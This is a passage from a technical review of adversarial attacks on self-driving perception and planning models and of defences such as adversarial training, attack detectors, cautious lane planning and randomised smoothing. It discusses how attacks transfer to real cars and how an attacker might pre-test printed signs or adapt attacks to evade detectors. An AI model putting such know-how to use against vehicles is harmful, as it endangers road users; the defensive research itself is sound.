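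Bouzidi and colleagues also report a test on a single recorded drive, with percentages consistent with a total of 12 scenes. On that drive, GTRS-Dense lost 26% of its score, the most of the four planners, and GTRS-Aug lost the least. The researchers suggest that augmented training made GTRS-Aug more resistant to the attack. Across all the drives, however, GTRS-Dense lost only 3% and GTRS-Aug had the second-largest loss, so the single drive is poor evidence for that explanation.

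### From a fooled detector to a missed stop sign

A component-level test checks whether one part of the system gives a wrong output, while a system-level test checks whether the car then crashes or breaks a traffic rule. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of test for attacks that hide stop signs from object detectors.

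In one study, researchers printed five adversarial stop signs from earlier research and filmed them from the road at distances of 45 down to 4 metres. They measured the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign at each distance. They then drove a simulated car at 25, 30 and 35 mph and randomly deleted its stop-sign detections at the measured rates. The most effective attack hid the sign in 71% of frames on average, but none of the five made the car run the sign in any setting where it stopped properly for an unaltered one.

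Even the 71% average overstates the attack's success. It covers nine distance bands and counts the five farthest, all beyond 20 metres, as almost complete successes, although that detector never found the unaltered sign there either. In the four nearer bands the average was 35%, and between 10 and 20 metres the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

The rest of the car's software also helped. A tracker remembers a detected sign and, with one common setting, drops it only after six missed frames in a row. If misses are independent, as they were in this simulation, the chance that any given six frames are all misses is

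70% of frames missed: 0.7⁶ ≈ 12%

30% of frames missed: 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.07%

To defeat the tracker, the attack has to work almost continuously before the car reaches its braking distance, about 15 metres at 30 mph. One of the attacked signs was still detected in 90% of frames at distances between 15 and 20 metres.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car, in a method they call SysAdv. The earlier attacks practised on all sign sizes equally. But a sign's width in pixels, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car approaching at constant speed spends far more frames seeing a small sign than a large one:

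frames per pixel of width ∝ 1/s²

A sign appears at a width near 20 pixels in four times as many frames as at a width near 40 pixels. SysAdv samples sign sizes in these proportions, using only distances at which the detector can recognise the sign and the car can still stop.

With both changes, the car ran the sign in 72% of runs, averaged over six combinations of attack, detector and speed. The component-level rates rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points. Correcting the sizes alone raised one attack's average miss rate from 71% to 74%, but it raised the violation rate at 25 mph from 0% to 90%. An attack can therefore be much more or less dangerous on the road than its component-level score suggests.

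The original stop-sign attacks don't always fail. When the simulated car braked more gently, one caused violations in up to half the runs. An existing T-shirt pattern designed to hide pedestrians caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs even before it was redesigned, and in 82% afterwards.

These results are hard to carry over to end-to-end models. A planner such as TransFuser has no tracker to keep track of a stop sign after the camera misses it, so it may lack this protection. But it replaces its path many times a second, so a single bad output has little effect. DERAIL's tests can't settle the question, because in NAVSIM the plan never changes the next image.

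### Simulated cars and small real ones

A small vehicle lets researchers attack a moving car without endangering anyone. For *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella built a 1:16 scale car and a matching simulation. The real and simulated cars drove an 11-metre track at up to 5 km/h. Three neural networks steered them in turn, including DAVE-2, the NVIDIA design behind PilotNet.

The attack added one fixed perturbation to the camera frames in software to push the steering left or right. Stocco and colleagues tested it at two strengths, either on the whole lap or only near bends, which gave 12 runs per network in each environment. The table shows the number of runs in which the car left the track, even briefly.

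| Network | Simulated car | Real car |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Chauffeur | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Epoch | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Stocco and colleagues compared the 36 pairs of simulated and real runs using a score that also reflects how early and how badly the car failed. The scores matched in 20 pairs, and the simulated car did worse in the other 16. The researchers suggest that noise and variation in real images weaken the perturbation.

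Ordinary image corruptions such as blur, fog and noise tended to affect the real car more than the simulated one. In 285 pairs of runs, the real car did worse in 76 and the simulated car in 44. The simulator therefore understated the effect of these corruptions, although it overstated the effect of computed perturbations.

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of environment. DAVE-2 failed every time on the real car, while Chauffeur never did. Chauffeur bases each steering command on features from the previous 100 frames. This may have helped, but it did the same in the simulator and still failed there in eight runs.

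Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks on simulated and real images, and they computed each perturbation from the target network's own training images. They compared the same kind of attack in two settings, but did not test whether a perturbation computed in simulation also works on the real car, as an attacker who planned in simulation would need it to.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked a small wheeled robot whose network picks a point on the road to steer towards. Each trial had five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. On the robot's own steering scale, the average deviation was 0.72 when they overwrote the steering command, 0.42 under PGD and 0.27 when they projected false lane lines onto the track.

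PGD ran on the robot's own computer, where it increased processing time by 3,360% and cut the frame rate by 68.5%. That would reduce the camera's normal 30 frames per second to about nine, so some of the steering deviation could have come from delayed frames rather than the perturbation. The settings also made this a weak test of a computed perturbation. PGD started from random noise within a budget of 1 in the network's normalised units, or roughly 58 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. It then took ten steps of 0.01, so the computed part could change a value by at most a tenth of the budget.

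In these two studies, only the projected lane lines reached an end-to-end model through a real camera on a moving vehicle. But the lines Nguyen and colleagues projected looked ordinary and weren't optimised against the network. They measured deviation from the average steering of an unattacked drive, so some of the 0.27 deviation could be normal steering. They also don't report how often the robot left the track.

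*MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that links a simulator's control commands to physical vehicles. It offers 23 digital attacks and 10 classed as physical, but it renders the textures for those 10 in software, so a test can involve a real vehicle without the attack being physical.

### Full-size cars

Tests on full-size cars usually replace part of the attack or the scene for safety. Sato and colleagues, for example, put false lane lines into the car's software. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) used a Lexus NX running openpilot, and the vehicle ahead was a plastic pipe frame with a picture of a car's rear attached.

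Both tests targeted driver assistance built from separate components. The results also need to be compared with normal driving, because the system may already be unsafe. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) found that openpilot was highly susceptible to patches and often failed to detect a vehicle close ahead when attacked with them. It also found that openpilot controlled its speed unsafely and aggressively without any attack.

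### Commercial traffic-sign recognition

An attacker targeting a commercial car knows neither the model nor the software around it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such success is common. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide signs from detectors, computed each on two substitute detectors, and drove four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years past the printed attacks.

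Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed-limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, substitute, car and sign. Each was run three times. In 28 combinations the car displayed the correct sign every time. In the other two, both involving stop signs and the same car, the attack worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, where the same attacks were transferred between research models. An attack that had earlier worked on an unnamed commercial vehicle failed on all four cars.

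Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that the cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. If such a car has n chances to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, then

hiding a real sign: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

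showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If an attack has five chances and a 50% success rate at each, hiding a sign works 3% of the time because it must succeed all five times, while showing a false sign works 97% of the time because it only has to succeed once. The commercial tests covered only hiding, so we may learn little from them about false signs.

However, memory of stop signs doesn't explain which cars resisted the attacks. The one car without it withstood every attack, and the only car that was fooled has it. Wang, Xie and colleagues describe memory as one potential factor, but differences between the makers' detectors may matter more.

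Three failures in three runs are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 63% for that combination. The test conditions also limit the result, because the cars moved at only 5 mph, on the roof of a car park in bright sun. At that speed a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so each detector had many more chances to find the sign, and a hiding attack might do better at normal speed.

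Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from a list of five that included the Tesla Model 3, but did not say which four. Even if they tested the Tesla, they measured only what appeared on the car's display, not whether the car would have stopped. They did not attack the steering or braking of a production end-to-end model.

### Is the danger overstated?

Attacks probably lose much of their effect between pixels and the road. DERAIL's attack lost most of its effect when its pixel changes became a patch. Attacks on steering networks lost some of theirs when the networks moved from a simulator to a small car, and sign attacks lost nearly all of theirs against commercial systems. Most of the attacks also require the model's weights, which manufacturers keep secret. The published record probably makes attacks look more reliable than they are. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, for example,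 excluded papers that reported no system-level failure, so the 21 papers they included can't show how often attacks fail.

These losses can't simply be multiplied, though, because they come from different attacks on different systems. Several also come from attacks nobody had adapted to the whole car. The violation rate for the stop-sign attacks rose from zero to 72% once their designers accounted for braking distance and sign size.

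A low average success rate is also a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do. In the commercial tests, each attack either always worked or never did, so an attacker could buy or rent the same model of car, try several signs in private and use only one that worked. Two of the six signs tried would have worked against the vulnerable car's stop-sign recognition, but none would have worked against the other cars, so this strategy depends heavily on the target.

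Numbers also favour the attacker in another way. Suppose that a pattern beside a busy road causes a crash for one passing car in 1,000, and that each pass is independent. After 1,000 cars, the chance of at least one crash is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An attacker who wants to harm a particular person gets no such help, because that person's car may pass only once.

There is too little evidence to say how vulnerable current end-to-end planners are to attacks on the road. The sign tests attacked detectors, and the small cars ran simple steering networks. Changing the attack to a patch caused a third as many added collisions for DiffusionDrive and almost none for GTRS-DP, so results for one planner may not hold for another. A useful next test would be to print DERAIL's patch, attach it to a vehicle and film it from a moving car, to measure how much of DiffusionDrive's 13.6% collision rate remains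 when the images come from a real camera.

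## Adversarial training, attack detection and cautious planning

Adversarial training exposes a driving model to attacks during training and teaches it to give the right output despite them. Other defences leave the trained model unchanged and either look for signs of an attack or make the car drive more carefully when its perception becomes unreliable.

### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that give a small average error on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that still give a small average error after an attacker has perturbed every image as harmfully as the budget allows:

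minimise over θ: (1/n) × Σ max L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), where each ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, which measures the error, and yᵢ is the correct output for image xᵢ. The attacker controls the maximum and the defender controls the minimum, so this is called a min-max objective. For a network that steers from one camera image, a single training step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of images, each with the steering angle that the human driver chose.
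2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image, to push the network's angle as far as possible from the human's.
3. Run the network on the perturbed images and compute the error against the same human angles.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error.

Adversarial training needs new perturbations for each update because the previous update changed the weights. With five PGD steps per image, each update takes six forward and backward passes instead of one, so training takes roughly six times as long.

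A made-up example shows what the network learns from this. Suppose that the correct angle is 0.1 radians, and that two sets of cues in the image both give it. One is a bright lane line, a single value of 0.5 with a weight of 0.2. The other is 1,000 faint details of 0.01 each, with weights of 0.01. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can shift the output by

lane line: 0.2 × 8/255 ≈ 0.006 radians

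faint details: 1,000 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.31 radians

Ordinary training does not favour the lane line over faint details in the image, or the reverse. Adversarial training teaches the network to rely on the lane line, which makes it much harder to fool. But if the lane line is worn away or covered in snow, the faint details may be the only cues left, and the network has learned to ignore them.

### Choosing what to attack

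In image classification the loss is easy to choose, because a faint perturbation doesn't change what the image shows, so any change to a correct label is an error. A driving model is normally trained on the path the human driver took, although several others may have been just as safe. A perturbation that makes the planner change lanes safely can therefore raise the loss a lot, while one that moves the path 30 centimetres into a kerb hardly raises it. Adversarial training against that loss may harden the model against the wrong perturbations. GTRS-Dense, for example, kept its collision rate steady under attacks that maximised a generic loss, but not under DERAIL, which aimed at dangerous motion.

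Planners such as UniAD are also trained on several tasks, each with its own loss. A perturbation can ruin the predicted map without changing the planned path, or degrade every task slightly and cause a crash. Adversarial training that attacks only the final plan does little to make the earlier modules robust, while attacking each module on its own task may train the model against errors that never affect the plan.

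The correct action can also change. If the perturbation budget is large enough to erase a pedestrian from the image, training on the original label teaches the model to brake for something it can't see. When the adversary is another road user, the correct action nearly always changes. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) and *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) both fine-tune planners against hostile simulated traffic and judge the resulting drive, since a recorded path would no longer be correct. This may help a planner handle a car that cuts in, but it doesn't train the planner on altered pixels.

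### Adversarial training for planners with several modules

Zhang and colleagues designed module-wise adaptive adversarial training (MA²T) for models like UniAD. It trains the model against noise added to the camera images and to four of the links between modules. As in the earlier attack on UniAD, PGD adjusts all the noise together to increase the sum of the task losses. In comparisons, this worked better than attacking only the plan or adjusting each piece of noise to attack its own task.

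The method also changes how much each task counts. Every 100 batches it compares each task's latest loss with the one before:

Rⱼ = latest loss of task j / previous loss of task j

γⱼ = exp((Rⱼ − average R) / standard deviation of R)

new weight of task j = 0.2 × old weight + 0.8 × N × γⱼ / Σγ

N is the number of tasks. A task whose loss is falling more slowly than the others gets more weight. If five tasks start with weights of 1 and have ratios of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 and 1.10, one update gives the slowest task a weight of about 2.5 and the fastest about 0.3. But the weights Zhang and colleagues report after training range only from 0.981 for the map to 1.023 for the planner. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, so the actual adjustment may have been much smaller.

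Training UniAD for one epoch (a full pass through the training data) took a day on eight large graphics cards, so they fine-tuned an already trained model for three epochs. They also fine-tuned a trained version of VAD, a planner that represents the scene as vectors, for ten epochs. The table gives the average planning error in metres over the next three seconds on nuScenes recordings. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks.

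| Attack | UniAD, ordinary training | UniAD, PGD training on images | UniAD, MA²T | VAD, ordinary training | VAD, MA²T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.46 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.47 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| PGD, l2 | 1.62 | 1.63 | 1.52 | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| PGD, l-infinity | 2.43 | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.31 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.24 |

Adversarial training looks worthwhile for UniAD. MA²T cut the error under AutoAttack by 0.77 metres and added 0.20 metres on clean images, and it beat ordinary PGD training in every test except FGSM. The trade-off looks poor for VAD, where the error rose by 0.35 metres on clean images and fell by at most 0.11 metres under attack.

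The VAD figures are also odd, because the defended model made smaller errors under FGSM and l-infinity PGD than on clean images. The worst perturbation for the plan would give an error of at least 1.08 metres, the clean-image error, since an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. These attacks were therefore weak, at least against the plan, and the defended VAD's true worst-case error must be higher than the table suggests.

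The size of the perturbations is also unclear. The test budget was 0.2 and the training budget for images was 0.8, but Zhang and colleagues also tried a training budget of 3.2, which would make no sense if pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

Unlike many defenders, the researchers designed three attacks specifically against MA²T. All three add noise between the modules as well as to the images. The most damaging one used all of its noise to disrupt the final plan. MA²T reduced UniAD's error under this attack by 3.49 metres, or 58%, which implies a fall from about 6.0 metres to 2.5. That is still nearly twice the defended model's error on clean images. An attacker who controls only the camera feed could not carry out this or other module-wise attacks.

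In closed-loop tests in CARLA, Zhang and colleagues added a universal perturbation to the camera images. It lowered UniAD's driving score only from 39.4 to 37.9, so the defence had little to recover, and the defended model scored 38.9 under attack. VAD's score fell from 37.7 to 25.6. Its defended version scored 35.4 according to the results table but 26.9 according to the text, so the defence recovered either most of the loss or almost none of it. They don't report the defended models' scores without an attack, so we can't tell how the defence affects ordinary driving.

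### What adversarial training costs in ordinary driving

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) had already measured this tradeoff for a simpler model in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, although Zhang and colleagues describe their own study as the first on adversarial training for end-to-end driving. Lechner's team trained networks to predict the curvature of the road from a camera image, with perturbation budgets from 0 to 8 on the usual pixel scale, then let each network steer in a simulator built from real recordings. Each network drove 100 runs in each of four conditions: summer and winter, which were in the training data, and autumn and night, which weren't. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

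Most networks with ordinary training finished all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. After adversarial training with the larger budgets, no network could drive safely even in these familiar conditions. Larger networks and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them through attention, handled adversarial training better than the small baseline. But it made every design drive worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn. Over all four conditions, ordinary training gave the best driving.

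This result fits the example of the lane line and the faint details, though nobody has shown that this is the reason. The driving runs contained no attacks, so they measured what adversarial training costs and not what it gains. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If a fraction p of drives come under attack, adversarial training prevents more crashes than it causes when

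p × (crashes prevented per attacked drive) > (1 − p) × (crashes added per ordinary drive)

Suppose a defence cuts the risk of a crash under attack from 40% to 10%, but adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk on every other drive. It would reduce crashes overall only if more than about one drive in 300 were attacked. No source gives an attack rate anywhere near that for real roads.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a four-wheeled robot that follows a person and starts or stops when its camera sees certain gestures. They trained the gesture network with FGSM at budgets of 0 (ordinary training), 1 and 2 steps out of 255, and counted the misread gestures that changed what the robot was doing in seven scenarios. There were 2 of these errors with ordinary training, 2 with a budget of 1 and 18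 with a budget of 2. People can't see a perturbation of 2 steps, so this was a very modest level of protection, yet it made the robot much less reliable.

Lechner and colleagues distinguish transient errors (isolated mistakes on single inputs), systematic errors (which affect every input) and conditional errors (which affect one region of inputs). In a car, feedback can correct a transient steering error, but a conditional one may last for as long as the car is on a certain kind of bend. Their theorem on conditional errors proves only that the expected loss is no higher inside the protected regions than outside them, assuming the training loss is at least as large as the limit enforced inside. It doesn't compare the outside loss with that of an ordinary network, so the evidence that adversarial training creates new errors comes from the experiments.

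Adversarial training may reduce accuracy on clean images less as networks grow. In their 2022 study, Lechner and colleagues trained vision transformers of three sizes to recognise the robot's gestures. Adversarial training used a perturbation budget of 8 and an extra step that perturbs the network's weights. Each cell gives accuracy on new, clean images, then accuracy on attacked validation images.

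| Size of network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 million parameters | 94.1% / 0.8% | 66.6% / 61.4% |
| 86 million | 82.3% / 11.7% | 80.0% / 76.0% |
| 304 million | 85.9% / 20.8% | 88.9% / 89.7% |

Adversarial training did not reduce the largest network's accuracy. This fits poorly with the study's conclusion that the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude, although the small network with ordinary training still had the best clean accuracy. The largest network had only 7.7 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Alpamayo R1. It remains an open and important question whether today's driving models would lose less accuracy from adversarial training.

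### Augmentation is a weaker substitute

Many planners are trained on images with ordinary alterations, such as blurring or darkening. This takes less computation than adversarial training because the alterations are chosen in advance, without attacking the current model, but the protection tends to be limited to similar alterations.

Fu and colleagues measured this for a vision-language-action model (VLA) with 2 billion parameters. They trained its planner on equal shares of clean, blurred and darkened images. The average drop in PDM score under those two corruptions fell from 2.20 points to 0.38, with no loss on clean images. Under three other corruptions (motion blur, heavy JPEG compression and random noise), the drop shrank by 0.61 points, and almost all of that came from motion blur, which is similar to the blur used in training. A later stage of reinforcement learning reduced the robustness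 somewhat. These were natural corruptions, so the results don't show how a VLA would respond to adversarial training. If augmentation against blur barely helps with noise, there is little reason to expect it to help with computed perturbations.

GTRS-Aug seems to be a limited exception, as it resisted DERAIL's patch on only one recorded drive. Bouzidi and colleagues credit its augmented training for this resistance, but note that it did not extend to pixel changes.

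### Detecting an attack from inconsistent images

A detector can work alongside a driving model without changing it. In designing the detector AD², Sahu and colleagues assumed that an attack disrupts the consistency between overlapping camera views or between successive frames. AD² takes images from three cameras at two successive time steps and condenses each image into 64 numbers. One attention layer compares the three views, another compares the two time steps, and a final layer labels the current images as clean or as affected by one of the three attacks the team tested in CARLA: blur, electromagnetic interference or the digital perturbation.

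AD² labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 clean ones. It has 1.1 million parameters and takes 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics card. The best competing detector labelled 98.1% of them correctly and has about 20 times as many parameters.

A perfect score on 1,780 clean samples still leaves room for many false alarms. At the usual 95% confidence level, no errors in n independent samples are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/n:

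3/1,780 ≈ 0.17% per sample

0.17% × 20 samples per second ≈ one false alarm every 30 seconds

The real rate could be far lower, but this test can't show that. The clean samples all came from one simulated route, so they also give little evidence about the rate with real cameras, in rain or in unfamiliar towns.

A more serious limit is that the detector was trained on all three attacks. The training data included pairs in which both moments were attacked, and AD² identified those too, so it can't have relied only on sudden changes between frames. It may have learned what these attacks look like, such as the coloured strips left by the interference. Detectors not trained on the attacks did much worse. Two that flagged unusual images caught all the blurred samples but none of the digitally perturbed ones. AD² could miss a new attack in the same way.

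An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Against a detector, the attacker could add the alarm to the objective:

maximise D(f(x + δ), f(x)) − λ × (detector's score for "attack")

A larger λ gives more weight to staying hidden. AD² is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker with a copy can compute gradients through it, as he does through the driving model. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published detectors with attacks adapted to them. Sahu and colleagues tested no adaptive attack. They argue that such an attack would need sound or radio patterns too precise to produce in a noisy environment. This is reasonable for two of the three attacks, but it doesn't apply to the digital perturbation, where the attacker sets the pixel values directly.

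The car also has to respond when the detector raises an alarm. Sahu and colleagues suggest a safe halt or a backup controller, but they did not build either. If the car stops at every alarm, an attacker can stop it with a crude attack that the detector easily spots, without fooling the driving model.

### Planning with uncertain lane lines

In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) modified openpilot to rely less on its perception when that perception becomes uncertain, and tested it against the road patch of Sato and colleagues. Openpilot's confidence in the lane lines dropped sharply as the car approached an effective patch, but stayed fairly steady on normal roads. The modified system uses such a drop as the trigger for relying less on perception.

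It then estimates how wrong each point on the lane lines might be. One network predicts both the position of the point and the expected spread of the error. The system also runs this network 20 times with a random 20% of its units switched off, and measures how much the answers differ:

total variance = predicted variance + variance between the 20 runs

Each lane line moves inwards by one standard deviation. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the two lines close into a triangle ahead of the car. The system takes a weighted average of the lines, with more weight on the more certain one, and mixes the result with openpilot's usual path:

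desired path = (1 − c) × cautious path + c × usual path

Here c is the confidence in the lane lines. If c is 0.3, and the patch has bent the usual path 1 metre to the left while the cautious path is 0.1 metres to the left, the car aims for

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37 metres

The system also keeps the last seven perception results, covering 0.35 seconds, and plans from the most confident of them. Finally, it brakes hard if the car is going too fast.

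In a driving simulator at 20 m/s, the patch moved the original openpilot 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways, enough to leave its lane, and the modified one only 0.1 to 0.4 metres. The reduction was 55% to 91%, depending on where the patch lay and how much of it the attacker could alter. The cautious path evidently accounts for much of the reduction, because the deviation still fell by about 67% on recorded highway images, where the speed was fixed. In the simulator, braking could also have contributed, since sideways drift depends on the square of the speed.

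Jiao and colleagues did not adapt the patch to their defence, and the defence has some obvious weaknesses. The trigger depends on the attacked network's confidence score, so an attacker could look for a patch that bends the path while keeping confidence high. The stored results help mainly at the start of the patch. The car covers 7 metres in 0.35 seconds, and one patch was 96 metres long, so the store soon holds only attacked frames. Randomly switching units makes gradients noisy, but an attacker can average over many runs, as EoT does with random views.

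In normal driving, a brief loss of confidence on a worn road would cause hard braking, which is dangerous on a busy motorway. The method also needs explicit lane lines with confidence scores, which a model that goes straight from images to a path doesn't supply. The nearest equivalent for such a model might be a separate check on the chosen path, which Bouzidi and colleagues recommend for planners like GTRS. That check would need its own information about obstacles, for example from LiDAR, or the same perturbation could mislead both the model and the check.

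### Why surviving known attacks is not a proof

A test with an attack gives the harm from one perturbation, while a safety guarantee has to cover every perturbation within the budget:

harm found by an attack ≤ worst harm within the budget ≤ proved upper limit

Stronger attacks raise the lower bound on the model's worst-case error, but testing cannot give an upper bound. For an image the size of PilotNet's, there are 2³⁹⁶⁰⁰ possible perturbations even if each value can only move up or down by the full budget. PGD tries a few dozen, following the gradient uphill, and may stop at a local maximum. Adversarial training has the same weakness, because it hardens the model only against the perturbations its own attack finds.

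A defence can also make an attack fail without making the model safer. Suppose a car rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before its network sees the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD cannot use it to find an attack, and the measured success rate falls to zero. But a value of 47 rounds to 32 and a value of 49 rounds to 64, so some small changes now have a larger effect. An attacker can find them by computing the gradient as if there were no rounding. DERAIL uses the same method when it replaces the planner's choice with a weighted average.

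Some test results reveal this kind of problem. An attack that takes several small steps should do at least as much damage as one that takes a single large step, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests on the undefended VAD, FGSM caused an error of 0.96 metres and five-step PGD with the same norm caused only 0.93.

Real upper limits can be calculated, but doing so takes a lot of computation. Deciding exactly whether a network withstands every perturbation of one image is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for large networks. A quicker method, interval bound propagation, replaces each input value with a range and calculates the range of every later value, layer by layer. The final range is certain to contain every possible output, but it is often far too wide. For instance, if a lies between 0 and 1, a − a is always 0, but subtracting the ranges separately gives anything from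 −1 to 1.

Lechner and colleagues used this method to train the network that steers their robot from 541 LiDAR readings. With ordinary training, the robot completed all seven test scenarios, but an attacker could make the network output a command to drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The mildest guarantee prevented this whenever three neighbouring readings were under 20 centimetres, and the robot trained with it completed five scenarios. With a stricter guarantee, which applied after a single short reading, the robot completed four, and with the strictest it completed none. Larger networks helped only slightly in the 2022 study. The best network with any guarantee reached 78.7% accuracy, just below the 80% that Lechner and colleagues considered necessary for acceptable driving. Its input was about a seventieth of the size of PilotNet's small image.

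## How randomised smoothing proves a bound, and what it costs

Randomised smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote over the outputs. It then proves a bound on how far the image can change without changing the result of the vote. The proof assumes nothing about the network's size or design, whereas interval bound propagation has to follow every layer.

### A vote among left, straight and right

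Take a base model f that looks at a camera image x and chooses left, straight or right. Smoothing adds a random number to every pixel value, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed model g returns whichever choice the base model makes most often:

g(x) = the choice c that maximises P(f(x + noise) = c)

Suppose σ is 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the base model chooses straight for 90% of the noisy copies, left for 7% and right for 3%. The smoothed model then chooses straight. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this noise has an l2 norm of about 194, hundreds of times larger than the perturbations the method protects against. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the noise as drowning out the attack.

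The guarantee applies only if the car acts on the smoothed model's output. The base model alone may be as vulnerable to adversarial perturbations as any other network.

### The theorem

Write pA for the winner's probability and pB for the runner-up's. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed model's choice stays the same under every perturbation whose l2 norm is below

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

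This R is the certified radius. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into z. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.07) is −1.48. In the driving example,

R = 0.5/2 × (1.28 + 1.48) = 0.69

If only the winner's share is known, the safe assumption is that all other votes go to a single rival. Then pB = 1 − pA, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), which gives 0.64 here.

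The first proof of this kind came from Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy is a theory about publishing statistics from a database without revealing much about any one person in it. Enough noise ensures that changing one record barely changes the distribution of the output. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. For every perturbation up to a chosen size, the right noise guarantees that

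average score for x ≤ eᵃ × average score for x + δ, plus b

where a and b are small numbers that depend on the noise. Applying this to the top choice and then to its rivals shows that the top choice survives if

top score > e²ᵃ × runner-up's score + (1 + eᵃ) × b

This produced the first certified defence that worked on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, but the bound is loose. When pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, it certifies a radius of at most about 0.39σ using the textbook privacy formula for normal noise, while the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives 1.28σ.

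### Why the bound holds

The proof shows that no perturbation within the radius can change the outcome, even for the worst base model that could have produced the observed votes.

1. Fix a perturbation δ. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form a cloud of the same shape around x + δ. In the first cloud the base model chooses straight with probability pA. How small could that share be in the second cloud?

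2. Take any noisy image z and compare how dense the two clouds are there. The ratio of the second density to the first is exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ²). It depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance.

3. The worst model spends its straight votes where they count for least in the second cloud, which is where the ratio is lowest. So it makes one flat cut across the direction of δ. It chooses straight for everything behind the cut and something else for everything in front. The region behind the cut is a half-space.

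4. No other model can do worse. A model that chooses straight for some images in front of the cut must withhold it from an equally probable set behind the cut, or its share in the first cloud would exceed pA. Swapping the two sets leaves pA as it was and lowers the share in the second cloud, because the ratio is higher in front of the cut than behind it.

5. Along the direction of δ, the noise is a single normal random number with standard deviation σ. The cut therefore lies a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) ahead of x. Seen from x + δ it is closer by ‖δ‖, so the smallest possible share for straight is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

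6. The same argument in reverse gives the largest possible share for a rival, Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ).

7. Straight still wins if the first share is larger than the second. Φ always increases, so this means Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the radius R.

In the driving example, under a perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.5, "straight" still gets at least 61% of the votes and "left" gets at most 32%. At a norm of 0.69, both limits reach 46%, so "straight" is no longer guaranteed to win.

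Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula can't be improved without knowing more about the base model. For any perturbation longer than R, some base model with the same vote shares gives a different smoothed answer. A particular network may still be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. For example, they construct a model whose smoothed answer never changes, although the theorem certifies only an arbitrarily small radius.

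### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the algorithm of Cohen and colleagues estimates it by sampling:

1. Run the base model on a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and pick the most frequent choice as the candidate.
2. Draw a much larger set of fresh copies, such as 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
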